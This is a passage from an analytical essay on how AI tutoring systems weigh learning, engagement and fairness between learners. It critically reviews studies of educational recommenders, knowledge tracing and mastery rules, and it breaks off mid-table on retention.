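The third reply appeals to consent. If the app tells Jiwoo that it favours hard lessons and lets her switch to easier ones, she has accepted the policy and can withdraw. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) count the rights to consent and to opt out as part of student autonomy, and recommend "dynamic" consent mechanisms. They also point out that students who opt out may lose the learning benefits, which raises a question of fairness. Consent means much less when a school requires the app or when the only alternative is no tutor.

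These replies narrow the charge but do not remove it. It is strongest against a company that hides its weights from an adult and gives her no way to change them. A company that secretly weights engagement instead of welfare also steers its users, and it cannot justify doing so as being for their good.

### Weighing values without a common unit

Skill gain and enjoyment are only two of the values at stake. Brighouse and three colleagues use "educational goods" for the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that help people and those around them to flourish. They group these under six capacities: economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy personal relationships, treating others as moral equals, and personal fulfilment. Decision-makers must also consider how the goods are distributed among children, along with other values such as childhood goods, parents'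 interests and respect for democratic processes. The four later wrote a book on the subject, *Educational Goods* (2018).

They say plainly that they have no method for converting these values into a common unit. Instead they propose a procedure in four parts, which decision-makers may need to revisit several times:

1. Identify the values at stake.
2. Identify the decisions and options that could affect them.
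3. Use evidence to judge how well each option serves each value.
4. Choose the option with the best expected outcome overall.

Brighouse and colleagues give the example of an official who must choose between three proposed schools. The first would raise disadvantaged pupils' achievement the most, but its harsh discipline would make many children's days less happy. The second would raise achievement slightly less but do more for other educational goods. The third would be best for democratic competence, though slightly worse for disadvantaged pupils in other respects. They do not say which school the official should pick, and admit that they have given no guidance on weighing the goods.

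The first three steps can settle some decisions by exposing dominated options. People can also make rough comparisons without a common unit. A policy that greatly improves Jiwoo's grammar and makes her evenings slightly duller is probably better for her, even if nobody can say exactly how much enjoyment the improvement is worth. The comparison remains difficult when the gains and losses are both large.

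Lindblom (2018), in *Goods, Principles, and Values in the Brighouse, Ladd, Loeb and Swift Framework*, argues that the framework derives educational goods from too narrow a conception of values. He would base them on an overlapping consensus instead of on flourishing. On his view, the company would look for aims that people with different ideas of a good life could all accept. This avoids choosing between hedonism and its rivals, but people who agree on the aims may still disagree about their weights.

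Some critics would object to any weights at all because they think certain values cannot be traded off against each other. They may mean that there is no fact about how much enjoyment equals a given gain in skill, or that the trade would be wrong even if someone could calculate the rate. Brighouse and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they say that some moral claims may limit the pursuit of flourishing.

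*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) shows why someone might object. The paper produces a preliminary ranking of tutors' replies by scoring each one on eight qualities and adding the scores using fixed weights. Guidance has a weight of 1, not revealing the answer 0.25, and tone 0.05. A reply that reveals the correct answer gets half marks for that quality, so it loses 0.125. An offensive reply gets no marks for tone, so it loses 0.05 compared with an encouraging one. If two replies are otherwise equal, one that insults the pupil but withholds the answer therefore outranks one that is encouraging but reveals it.

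The low weight may do little harm if offensive replies are rare. Even so, most teachers would probably say that insulting a pupil should be ruled out, rather than treated as a small harm to weigh against good teaching.

The usual reply is that every design makes such trades anyway. The tutoring company has to launch something, and whatever it launches will give learners some amount of skill and enjoyment. Brighouse and colleagues make a similar point about officials' decisions, which affect all these values whether or not officials consider them.

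This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid the choice by refusing to discuss weights. But it doesn't show that the values trade off at a single rate, since some choices, such as launching the compromise policy B, are not consistent with any weight. A company can also rule out insults with a guardrail and use weights only for the values it is willing to trade.

### Who might set the weights

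Developers set the weights by default. They know what the system can do, but their employer gains from engagement, and they may never meet a learner. They still have influence when an algorithm adjusts the weights. In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026), software for teaching physical skills automatically moves weight towards objectives the learner has not yet met, while a second term keeps the weights close to a starting set. People still choose the objectives, the starting weights and the strength of the second term.

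Developers can also infer weights from human judgements. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) scored conversations between Dutch high-school students and an AI tutor on 14 features, and based each feature's weight on its correlation with human-labelled learning outcomes. A correlation can show which features tended to accompany good outcomes, but not which are worth encouraging. Anyone who thinks curiosity, one of the 14 features, is good in itself might want to give it more weight than this method does.

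Teachers know their courses and students, and they gain less than developers do from the time students spend in the app. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) studied tools that instructors had designed. Of 4,898 students, 2,019 answered its survey, and about 16 times as many said the AI aids had improved their educational experience as said the aids had worsened it. Students rated the tools as a whole, so the ratings do not show that instructors weigh goals better than developers would. Teachers also have other interests, such as a lighter workload.

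Asking learners is the most clearly appealing option, but the answer depends on how it is done. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025) summarises what students, teachers, parents and developers care about in classroom AI, but it rates most of the concerns it lists as "high", so the ratings give no guidance on what to give up.

Han and colleagues showed 132 Australian university students video scenarios of systems that monitor attention or emotion by camera, then asked them to choose between six values, two at a time. Autonomy and privacy came first, followed by transparency, accuracy and fairness, with benefit to learning last. The prospect of being watched by a camera probably made privacy seem more urgent, and the students might rank the values differently for an app that only picks lessons. The ranking also doesn't measure how much more one value counts than another.

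Rothstein and Jacobsen (2007), in *A Test of Time*, asked American school superintendents, school board members and the general public to divide 100 points among eight goals of public education. They used a fixed number of points because they reasoned that most people would have said yes if asked separately whether schools should do more for the arts or for history. Superintendents gave the most points to basic academic skills and the next most to critical thinking, but the two together received less than half. The rest went to goals such as social skills, citizenship, health and the arts. The public and board members had similar priorities.

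The list of options matters too. Youth Today's *Americans say character education is schools top job* (2023) describes a survey in which 1,087 parents and 1,010 other adults had to choose between sets drawn from 57 purposes of education. Practical skills came first and preparation for college came 47th. Neither survey covered tutoring software, but the point-allocation method would be easy to adapt for it.

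Turning survey answers into weights requires further decisions. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) surveyed 91 students and 60 lecturers separately about what they wanted from a university timetable. The researchers rescaled the scores by the typical size of each measure. Students rated inconvenient class times, but the researchers decided how many mild complaints equal a severe one by counting "extreme inconvenience" as 10 points and "minimal inconvenience" as 1.

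A regulator could impose the same weights on every company, so that none lost customers by giving more weight to skill. But Rothstein and Jacobsen criticise the American No Child Left Behind law for holding schools responsible only for test scores in basic academic skills. They cite a survey in which 97 per cent of high-poverty districts had introduced minimum times for reading, compared with 55 per cent of low-poverty districts, and one superintendent expected to cut his district's music programme. A regulator that required tutoring apps to maximise test gains could likewise push out everything the test does not cover. It would do less damage if it set a minimum for skill gain and left the rest to companies and learners.

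A deliberative procedure would bring the parties together to agree on weights. *Surfacing Isolated Learners with Outcome-Independent Mediation of Feedback between Teachers and Students* (2026) describes design sessions of this kind for a system that ranks course topics by how urgently they need attention. The resulting weights were 0.70 for students' difficulties with a topic, 0.20 for disagreement between two measures of those difficulties, and 0.10 for teachers' concerns. Other weights gave similar rankings.

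The third weight, for teachers' concerns, could not have affected the ranking of topics. The measure of those concerns was a single figure for the whole course, 0.22, so it added the same 0.022 to every topic's score.

The outcome of any such procedure also depends on who takes part. Perera, Valant and Zerbino (2026), in *A survey of America's school board members*, found that board members thought their priorities matched those of their communities but not those of the most vocal people. Open meetings to set a tutor's weights could attract a similar vocal minority and miss learners like Jiwoo, who quietly close the app when a lesson gets hard.

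## Tests on logged data: recommenders and lesson planners with several goals

Once the weights are set, designers need to know how the system would behave. Testing every version on real learners is slow, and a bad version could harm them, so researchers usually begin with offline evaluation, in which they estimate a new policy's performance from data logged under an old one.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

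Researchers can test a new system on logged data in several ways. They can hide the later part of each learner's record and check whether the system predicts it. If the old system chose at random, they can look only at the learners who received what the new one would have given them. Or they can fit a statistical model of learners to the logs and test the new system on simulated learners.

All these methods evaluate the new policy using behaviour recorded under the old one. Suppose Jiwoo's app has set hard grammar exercises only for learners who were already doing well, and 95 per cent of them came back the next day. A model fitted to these logs may predict that hard exercises bring people back. A policy of setting them for everyone would then look excellent offline. It might drive away learners who struggle, but the offline test would miss this because the logs don't show how those learners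 respond to hard exercises.

Random choices remove this bias, but they leave little data on any one long sequence. If an app picks one of two exercises at random at each step, only one learner in 1,024 will follow a given path of ten steps, or about 33 people on a platform with 33,700 learners. Probably nobody would follow a given path of twenty steps. Researchers who want to test a month of lessons therefore have to rely on a model.

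### Predicting choices that students already made

Ran, Hu and Kan, in *PM K-LightGCN*, hid part of the record. Their data covered 41,304 university students, 5,179 courses and 1.4 million enrolments between 2010 and 2020. They wanted a recommender that predicted enrolments accurately and also suited each student's taste for popular or niche courses. They measured that taste as follows:

- A course's popularity is the logarithm of its average enrolment per semester.
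- A student's preference is the average popularity of the courses she has taken.
- The mismatch is the average gap between her preference and the popularity of the ten courses recommended to her.

The system first lists the 50 courses it predicts she is most likely to take. A filter then keeps the ten whose popularity is closest to her preference.

| Measure | Accuracy only | With the filter | Change |
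|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (lower is better) | 1.109 | 0.920 | −17.0% |
| Hit rate: how often the ten include the course she took | 0.7905 | 0.7570 | −4.2% |
| NDCG: similar, with more credit for a high rank | 0.3346 | 0.3000 | −10.3% |

Ran and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as only 4 per cent, but the measure that takes rank into account fell by 10 per cent. They state no weight, but the length of the first list acts as one, since a list of ten would leave the filter nothing to choose and a list of all 5,179 courses would ignore accuracy. Testing several lengths would have produced a rough Pareto front, but they report results for only one. Other researchers use the same kind of re-ranking to pursue fairness between learners.

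It is unclear whether the lower accuracy harmed anyone. The hidden records show what students chose with the information they had, so a course that a student would have loved but had never heard of counts as a miss. Ran and colleagues cite experiments by Pardos and Jiang in which students switched to relevant courses they had not known about. The evidence that the filter helps is also weak. The mismatch fell because the filter selects courses by that same measure, and a student's "preference" includes the large core courses that her degree required. The researchers could not run a user study because their data had no information about course content.

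A university course involves at least one other party, the instructor. Zheng (2019), in *Discovering the Impact of Student Communities in Educational Recommendations*, considers class projects, where some students look for an easy option and instructors want them to attempt something challenging. Each project's score is a weighted sum:

score = α × student's utility + (1 − α) × instructor's utility

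A student rates a project on how interesting it is, how convenient its data would be to process and how easy it looks. Her utility depends on how closely these ratings match what she wants. The instructor's utility depends on how far the project's ratings for data and ease differ from the instructor's minimum requirements. The dataset contained 3,306 ratings that 269 students gave to 70 possible projects, and there was one instructor.

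Zheng set α with an optimisation algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm maximised utility gained minus utility lost, a measure that already contains a judgement about how one party's losses compare with another's gains. Zheng also notes that the best α may differ from one half merely because the two utilities have different distributions, so a university could not use the learned value to determine how much the instructor's opinion counts.

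The basic version scored worse than a recommender that considered only students. A version that corrected for differences in how students and instructors perceive projects scored better than both. Zheng then grouped similar students into communities and gave each community's shared preferences some influence, which raised the best score by about another 2 per cent. On the student side, that version gave 72 per cent of the weight to the student's own utility and 28 per cent to her community's. None of these scores measures learning, so they cannot show whether students learned more from the projects the instructor favoured.

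### Learning and engagement in a science game

Sawyer, Rowe and Lester (2017), in *Balancing Learning and Engagement in Game-Based Learning Environments with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, made engagement a goal in its own right for a planner that adapts a middle-school science game during play. The planner chooses hints, feedback and problem scenarios, and it receives one reward for learning and another for engagement.

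The planner combines the rewards in a weighted sum. An algorithm called Convex Hull Value Iteration uses a model of the game, here derived from logs of earlier students. For each situation, it keeps every action that would be best under at least one pair of weights. The designers can then choose any weights and look up the matching policy without retraining. Like any method that uses a weighted sum, this one can miss compromises such as the tutoring company's policy B.

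The abstract reports that the resulting policies balanced the two rewards better than policies trained on a single objective. This is not surprising, since a planner trained on both rewards should normally balance them better than one trained on only one. It would be more useful to know how much learning was lost for each gain in engagement, but the abstract gives no figures and does not define the rewards. The engagement measure may have come from a questionnaire, cited in the paper, on "presence", the feeling of being inside a virtual environment.

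In earlier work by the same group, *Optimizing Player Experience in Interactive Narrative Planning*, Rowe, Mott and Lester describe the experience of an interactive story as inherently subjective, so any single engagement score is open to dispute. In a later paper, *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Pedagogical Planning for Narrative-Centered Learning Environments*, Fahid, Rowe and colleagues identify scarce training data as a significant challenge for planners of this kind. With fewer students in the logs, the planner must more often estimate the effect of an action in situations that few students reached.

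### Choosing the next exercise

Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky, in *Proximity-Based Educational Recommendations*, name four goals for a system that picks a student's next problem: suiting her ability, adjusting the difficulty, increasing her knowledge and serving her interests. They argue that pursuing one goal alone can backfire. Problems she is sure to solve may bore her and teach her little, while problems full of new concepts may be too hard and discourage her.

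Their system, PEAR, recommends the problem with the highest proximity score:

proximity = (1 − expected score on the problem) × similarity between her knowledge and the problem's concepts

A problem with an expected score and a similarity of 0.9 each gets 0.09, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.24, so PEAR would choose the second. The formula has no term for the interest goal and no stated weights. But multiplying the factors weights them implicitly, since halving one always cancels out doubling the other, and the paper gives no justification for this weighting.

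In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the model calculates both factors from the same comparison of the student's knowledge with the problem's concepts. If the comparison is positive, her expected score is above one half and the similarity is positive. If it is negative, her expected score is below one half, and the similarity and proximity are both negative. PEAR therefore ranks every untried problem that she would probably fail below every untried problem that she would probably solve. For a problem she has just tried, it uses her actual score. A correct answer makes the proximity zero, while a wrong one gives the problem more than twice the proximity of an untried problem with the same similarity.

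The test data came from 86 students on an introductory Java course, who made 17,741 attempts at 103 problems in whatever order they liked and took a test before and after the course. Wang and colleagues fitted three models of how students answer: Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) and their own DQKT, which PEAR also uses. They then used each model to simulate students while PEAR and the policies it was compared with chose the problems. Another model predicted the final test score from the first test and the estimated mastery of 21 topics. Since no simulator behaves exactly like a student, the researchers counted one policy as better than another only if it did better under all three.

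These are the predicted final scores, from 0 to 1, after 20 problems:

| Policy | BKT simulator | DKT simulator | DQKT simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 0.740 | 0.746 | 0.736 |
| Problem she is most likely to get right, by DKT's estimate | 0.725 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Topic order set by experts | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Random order | 0.694 | 0.696 | 0.694 |

PEAR came first under every simulator, beating the experts' order by two to three points out of 100. Wang and colleagues write that it was the only policy to beat the experts' order consistently, but their own results show that the rule in the second row, which has a single goal, did so too. That rule's lead over the experts was roughly half of PEAR's, or more. The evidence for balancing several goals is the remaining gap of about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

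The advantage also faded in longer sequences. After 50 or 100 problems, at least one single-goal policy beat PEAR in at least one simulator. The results for ten problems are doubtful because all 15 scores in the BKT column are identical to those in the DKT column for 30 problems. One of the columns was probably copied by mistake.

After 100 problems, random order beat the experts' order under all three simulators. Wang and colleagues suggest that simulated students following the experts' order may get stuck, because they cannot move on until they answer correctly. A teacher would probably let a real student move on. The simulated students also do as many problems as the researchers assign and cannot get bored or give up, so the test leaves out discouragement, which was one of the reasons for balancing the goals.

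### Engagement as the chance of staying

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, do account for learners who leave. Their system, AI-Tutor, chooses which English word a learner should study next. The researchers, one of whom works for MaiMemo, developed it with data from the company's vocabulary app, which has more than two million daily users.

The reward for each word has two parts:

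reward = (1 − chance she already remembers the word) + β × increase in the memory's half-life

The half-life is the time it takes for her chance of remembering the word to fall to 50 per cent. Suppose a word has a half-life of four days and she last saw it four days ago. Her chance of remembering it is 0.5, so the first part is also 0.5. If reviewing the word lengthens the half-life to seven days, the increase is 3. With β at 0.1, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The weight β is explicit, but the researchers chose 0.1 by trying six values and keeping the one that performed best, rather than by asking how much a new word matters compared with a lasting memory.

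Engagement enters through the estimate of what a choice is worth in the long run:

value of a choice = reward now + chance she continues × expected value of what follows

Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed discount factor, such as 0.99, in place of the chance of continuing. The table compares the two for three invented kinds of word. For simplicity, each kind has a constant reward and chance of continuing, and the course never ends. The value is then the reward divided by either one minus the discount factor or one minus the chance of continuing.

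| Kind of word | Reward | Chance she continues | Value with a fixed 0.99 | Value with the chance she continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.90 | 90 | 9 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.95 | 50 | 10 |
| Very easy | 0.1 | 0.98 | 10 | 5 |

The tutor chooses hard words with the fixed factor, and moderate ones when it accounts for the chance that the learner might leave. It still avoids very easy words because she would learn so little from them, even though they would keep her longest.

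The logs covered 33,700 learners, 6,180 words and more than 23 million study records. The learners had received words in random order, which reduces the bias from an earlier policy's choices. But few random sequences would resemble AI-Tutor's lessons, which build up difficulty and schedule reviews over weeks, so Zhai and colleagues trained it on simulated learners. They then tested it on a second simulator of the same design, fitted to different people. This guards against results that depend on one group of learners, but not against errors in the simulators' shared design.

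| Part of the study | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Words shown and whether the learner carried on | Logs |
| Whether she remembered a word | Logs of her own report |
| Perfect recall just after studying a word | Assumption |
| Dropping out or finishing the course under AI-Tutor | Simulation |
| Final exam answers | Simulation, from estimated memory strength |

In each test, 1,000 simulated learners had 28 days to learn 1,000 words, with 150 interactions a day. Under AI-Tutor, 31.1 per cent finished the course, compared with 11.2 per cent under DRL-SRS, the best existing method in the comparison. The average exam score was 55.9 per cent under AI-Tutor and 22.4 per cent under DRL-SRS. Under a policy that always chose the word the learner was least likely to remember, nearly all learners had dropped out by about day 20.

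Zhai and colleagues also tested a version without engagement, which used a fixed factor of 0.99. They report that this hurt performance more than removing any other component. They give the scores only in a plot, but they say every reduced version still beat DRL-SRS, so this version's completion must have been between 11.2 and 31.1 per cent.

This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of modelling engagement. For 31.1 per cent of learners to last 4,200 interactions, the average chance of continuing after each one must be about 0.9997, assuming that learners can drop out after any interaction, as they can in training. At that rate, a reward one day ahead keeps about 96 per cent of its value. The version without engagement used a discount factor of 0.99, which leaves only 22 per cent of that reward's value and makes a reward a week ahead worth almost nothing. It therefore also gave far less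 weight to later rewards, a serious handicap when the aim is to remember words for an exam four weeks away. Testing a version with a fixed factor of 0.9997 would separate the effect of modelling engagement from the effect of giving later rewards more weight.

Another reduced version left out the reward for lasting memory. In an example with one simulated learner, it had introduced 326 words by day 7, compared with 288 for the full system. By the end it had covered 691 words and the exam score was 51.8, compared with 781 words and 63.2 for the full system. The learner wants both to learn new words quickly and to remember them, but the worse policy would have looked better on a count of new words after one week.

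### Whether the platform's goals are in the objective

According to the survey *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, academic research has largely focused on the user, while commercial systems have regularly pursued broader objectives. These five studies also focus mostly on the user.

| Study | Goals | How they combine | Platform goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues | Predicted enrolment, popularity match | Shortlist, then filter | None |
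| Zheng | Student's and instructor's utilities | Weighted sum | None |
| Sawyer and colleagues | Learning, engagement in a game | Weighted sum, for any weights | None stated |
| Wang and colleagues | Suitable difficulty, knowledge growth | Product | None |
| Zhai and colleagues | New words, lasting memory, continued study | Sum of learning rewards, with future rewards scaled by the chance of continuing | Retention, only as a means to learning |

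None of them includes revenue. Sawyer and colleagues come closest to trading learning directly against engagement, but engagement in a school science game may simply be part of a good lesson. The interests of Zheng's instructor differ from the students' but are still educational.

Zhai and colleagues include course completion in their objective, which a company would certainly care about, since learners who finish a 28-day course have kept using the app. But the objective gives no credit for use that brings no learning. A company that also earned money from each interaction might add a reward for each one. If it added 0.5 per word in the invented example, the values would become 14 for hard words, 20 for moderate words and 30 for very easy ones. The tutor would then choose the very easy words, and its learners would stay longest and learn least per word.

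The simulated exam could not reveal this conflict in AI-Tutor as it stands, because none of the versions compared had a separate reward for use. An offline test would need logs of what the company gains as well as what learners remember. The public data from Santa, a Korean app for English-test practice, include payments and refunds, so a researcher could try to predict renewals alongside unaided accuracy. The predictions would still depend on how people behaved under Santa's existing policy and prices.

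## Fairness between learners: offline tests and patterns of use

A tutor can raise average skill gain by helping its best learners while the others fall behind. Designers can guard against this by making fairness between learners an objective too, but they first have to decide what should be equal across learners.

### Four ways to count fairness

In an invented example, a school has 20 hours of tutoring software to share between a strong pupil and a weak one. An even split gives each pupil 10 hours, while a tilted split gives the strong pupil 6 and the weak pupil 14. Both pupils later take a test without the software.

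| Policy | Strong pupil's score | Weak pupil's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Tilted split | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Equal opportunity concerns what the school offers each pupil, in this case the hours, while equal outcome concerns what each pupil can do at the end. An adequate minimum requires everyone to reach a certain level and ignores differences above it. The school could also add up the scores but give extra weight to whoever is worst off.

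| Way of counting | Even split | Tilted split | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: difference in hours | 0 | 8 | Even |
| Equal outcome: difference in scores | 0.5 | 0.1 | Tilted |
| Minimum of 0.4: pupils who reach it | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Minimum of 0.5: pupils who reach it | 1 | 2 | Tilted |
| Weak pupil counts double: total | 1.7 | 1.6 | Even |
| Weak pupil counts four times: total | 2.5 | 2.6 | Tilted |

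The minimum is a guardrail, and the extra weight is explicit. The split tilted toward the weak pupil has the higher weighted total only if that pupil counts more than three times as much as the strong one.

Equal outcome can favour a policy that helps nobody. If the school wasted most of the strong pupil's hours and both pupils scored 0.4, the gap would disappear, even though the even split would leave at least one pupil better off and neither worse off. Equal opportunity has a different problem, because ten hours may be enough for one pupil and far too few for another.

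### Equal opportunity in course recommendations

In *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations*, Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2021) apply equal opportunity to the courses that a platform recommends. They score each learner's list of ten courses from 0 to 1 on seven principles based on research into curriculum design.

| Principle | A list scores well if |
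|---|---|
| Familiarity | Its mix of subjects matches the learner's past courses |
| Validity | The courses have had recent updates |
| Learnability | It covers the different levels of difficulty evenly |
| Variety | The courses combine formats such as video, articles and podcasts |
| Quality | Other learners gave the courses high ratings |
| Manageability | The classes are small |
| Affordability | The fees are low |

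The platform sets a target for each principle. A learner's "consistency" is one minus the average gap between the targets and the list's scores. Marras and colleagues set every target to 1 and weighted the principles equally, so consistency was simply the average of the seven scores. They then measured fairness across all learners:

equality = 1 − Gini index of the learners' consistency scores

The Gini index, which economists often use for incomes, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. For two learners with consistency scores of 0.5 and 0.7, equality (one minus the Gini index) is about 0.917. If both scores rise by 0.2, equality rises to about 0.938, so a platform can improve on this measure without narrowing the gap between learners.

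The data came from COCO, a collection of ratings from an online course platform. Marras and colleagues kept only learners with at least four ratings before a cut-off date and one after it, so that each had enough history. This left 43,021 of the original 4.1 million learners, about 1 per cent, so the test provides little evidence about people who tried one course and left. They compared ten recommenders, five of which appear below. They measured accuracy with NDCG, the rank-sensitive measure that Ran and colleagues also used, based on the courses that each learner went on to rate.

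| Recommender | Accuracy | Average consistency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random courses | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.872 |
| Most popular courses | 0.035 | 0.516 | 0.795 |
| ItemKNN: courses with similar audiences | 0.021 | 0.615 | 0.891 |
| ItemKNN-CB: courses with similar descriptions | 0.042 | 0.699 | 0.959 |
| CoupledCF: past choices and course categories | 0.013 | 0.717 | 0.969 |

Recommending the most popular courses had the lowest equality, even though it gives everyone nearly the same list. This is mainly due to familiarity, since a list dominated by programming courses fits a programmer's history better than a musician's. In an earlier version of the study, *Equality of Learning Opportunity in Personalized Recommendations* (Marras, Boratto and colleagues, 2020), familiarity and overall consistency had a correlation of 0.99 for this recommender. It is debatable whether the musician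 has less opportunity, because she might have welcomed something new.

Accuracy and equality did not clearly conflict at this stage, as the most accurate recommender was also the second most equal. To increase equality further, Marras and colleagues re-rank each list. Their program fills the ten places one at a time, choosing the course with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × predicted relevance + λ × consistency of the list with that course added

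The weight λ runs from 0, which keeps the original list, to 1, which ignores the learner's predicted interests. The formula has no term for equality. It raises each learner's consistency separately, and the researchers rely on their finding that recommenders with higher average consistency also had higher equality.

Equality rose, and it rose more when they gave extra weight to the principles on which the lists fell furthest short. The sizes of the gains and losses appear only in plots. The abstract calls the loss of accuracy "negligible", but ItemKNN and ItemKNN-CB, the two most accurate of the eight personalised recommenders, lost the most, while the others had little accuracy to lose. Part of the explanation is the scale of the scores. ItemKNN-CB's relevance scores were bunched near zero, so consistency could dominate the sum even when λ was small.

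Re-ranking replaced five of the ten courses recommended to one learner and reduced the list's average fee from about 153 to 59. It also put a course with 414,169 learners first, despite the principle of favouring small classes. Marras and colleagues note that her new list was slightly less up to date. For most of the recommenders, re-ranking also lowered the average rating of the recommended courses.

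Cheaper courses may help a learner with little money but could reduce the platform's income. The researchers leave open how to combine educational principles with business goals. They did not test with live learners and had no data on what anyone learned. Their learnability score rewards a mix of levels, so a mixed list gets full marks for a complete beginner even though many of its courses are too advanced for her.

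### How one mastery rule can fail slower learners

Many tutoring systems apply the same rule to everyone. They set exercises on a skill until the estimated probability that the learner knows it passes a threshold, typically 95 per cent. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, judge such rules by equal outcomes, so they consider it fair for slower learners to take longer if everyone reaches the same level. Since a tutor could achieve this by giving everyone enormous amounts of practice, they also count the exercises that learners did not need.

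Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a common way to estimate mastery, uses four probabilities:

- that the learner knows the skill at the start
- that she learns it during any one exercise
- that she guesses correctly without knowing it
- that she slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners with a 5 per cent chance of learning the skill at each exercise and fast learners with a 30 per cent chance. None of the learners knew the skill at the start, and the chances of guessing and slipping were both 20 per cent. They then fitted one model to a mixed group of 200 learners. The estimated chance of learning was 9.6 per cent, too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

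Suppose a learner answers her first four exercises correctly. Their parameters give the following probabilities that she now knows the skill:

| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The tutor's estimate, from the shared model | 97% |
| True figure for a slow learner | 84% |
| True figure for a fast learner | 99% |

The tutor moves both learners on. The shared model overestimates how quickly the slow learner picks up the skill, so it attributes too few of her correct answers to guessing. The threshold is the same for everyone, but a slow learner who passes it can be much more likely not to know the skill.

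The full simulations used 5,000 learners of each type. The simulations also included a simpler rule, common in learning software, that moves learners on after a set number of correct answers in a row. The last two columns show the average number of unneeded exercises among those who learned the skill.

| Rule | Slow learners who missed the skill | Fast learners who missed it | Unneeded exercises, slow | Unneeded exercises, fast |
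|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Separate, accurate models | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The shared model was still much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice, which would have required about 46 unnecessary exercises per learner to reduce the gap to the same size.

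Separate models reduced the gap from 5.2 percentage points to 1, partly because more fast learners failed to master the skill. A designer who cares only about equal outcomes would count the smaller gap as an improvement. Requiring five correct answers instead of three helped both groups but gave them about five more unneeded exercises each. In that comparison, the trade-off is between mastery and time rather than between slow and fast learners.

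Fitting a separate model to each group also fails if the tutor is based on the wrong theory of learning. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing treats a skill as something a learner either has or lacks. In a second set of simulations, learners improved gradually with practice. With a shared model, slow learners had on average a 49 per cent chance of answering the next question correctly at the point of declared mastery, compared with 60 per cent for fast learners. Separate models left the gap at 11 points and lowered both figures.

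The reason is that the fitted model counted many wrong answers as slips. Its estimated chance of slipping was 41 per cent, which meant that even a learner who knew the skill would answer correctly only 59 per cent of the time. When Doroudi and Brunskill used a model that assumed gradual improvement, both groups reached about 95 per cent. The same model also worked for learners who acquired the skill all at once, but it gave slow learners an average of 19.4 unneeded exercises and fast learners 9.7.

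These simulated learners practised a single skill and could not give up, but data from real students offer some support. Doroudi and Brunskill cite Corbett and Anderson, who introduced the technique in 1994 and found that it gave below-average students less practice than they needed. Adjusting the model for each student improved its predictions, but weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material. Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found a similar pattern with a rule of ten correct answers in a row. Students who had taken longer to reach ten were more likely to get the next question wrong.

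### Who uses an AI tutor, and how

Knowledge tracing estimates what each learner knows, whereas a chatbot's logs mainly contain conversations, and groups of students may differ in what they ask rather than how often they ask it. In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model tutor built into a commercial learning platform. They selected the ten higher-education institutions with the highest adoption rates and the 20 highest-adoption classes at each, for a sample of 11,406 class enrolments in spring 2025.

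Even in these classes, only 60.8 per cent of students used the tutor. Half of the users had five conversations or fewer, while the most active quarter had at least 19. The researchers divided the logs into 113,255 conversations and grouped them by ten features, including length, timing, signs of copying and pasting, and phrases such as "how to understand".

| Type of conversation | Main features | Share of all conversations | Highly selective institutions | Other institutions |
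|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Long, with many questions about understanding | 14.0% | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| Routine learning | Short, mostly in the first half of term | 44.5% | 58.9% | 40.4% |
| Exam-driven | Short, mostly near the end of term | 31.2% | 10.7% | 37.0% |
| Shallow | Brief, with pasted questions and requests for answers | 10.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The last two figures for shallow conversations are the remainder after subtracting the other types. Judging by these figures, pasting in questions was about as common at highly selective institutions as elsewhere. The differences in deep conversations and in timing were larger.

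Students at the two kinds of institution did not differ significantly in whether they used the tutor or how many conversations they had. A company that compared only those measures would conclude that both groups were getting the same service. Students also differed in their habits. Shallow conversations were followed by another shallow one 47 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for deep conversations.

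Use of the tutor also varied by subject. Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses were less likely to use it than other students (51 per cent against 71), and a larger share of their conversations were shallow (15.4 per cent against 8.6). Chen and colleagues suggest that weekly problems with definite answers may encourage brief requests. If so, the coursework explains part of the pattern, and it would be unfair to label the students as shallow learners.

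Chen and colleagues could not tell from the logs which students learned more. They had no course grades, demographic data or record of students' use of other chatbots. A student who pastes in a problem and studies the answer carefully may learn more than one who has a long, confused conversation. Exam-driven use may also be a sensible way to revise. Only three of the ten institutions were highly selective, so one university's teaching or exam calendar could explain much of the difference.

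### Does fairness cost retention?

Helping weaker learners could drive away the stronger majority, as a company might object, but average retention can also rise while retention among weaker learners falls. In an invented example, an app has 800 faster learners and 200 slower ones, and the company measures how many are still active after a month.

| Version | Faster learners who stay | Slower learners who stay | All who stay |
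|---|---|---|---|
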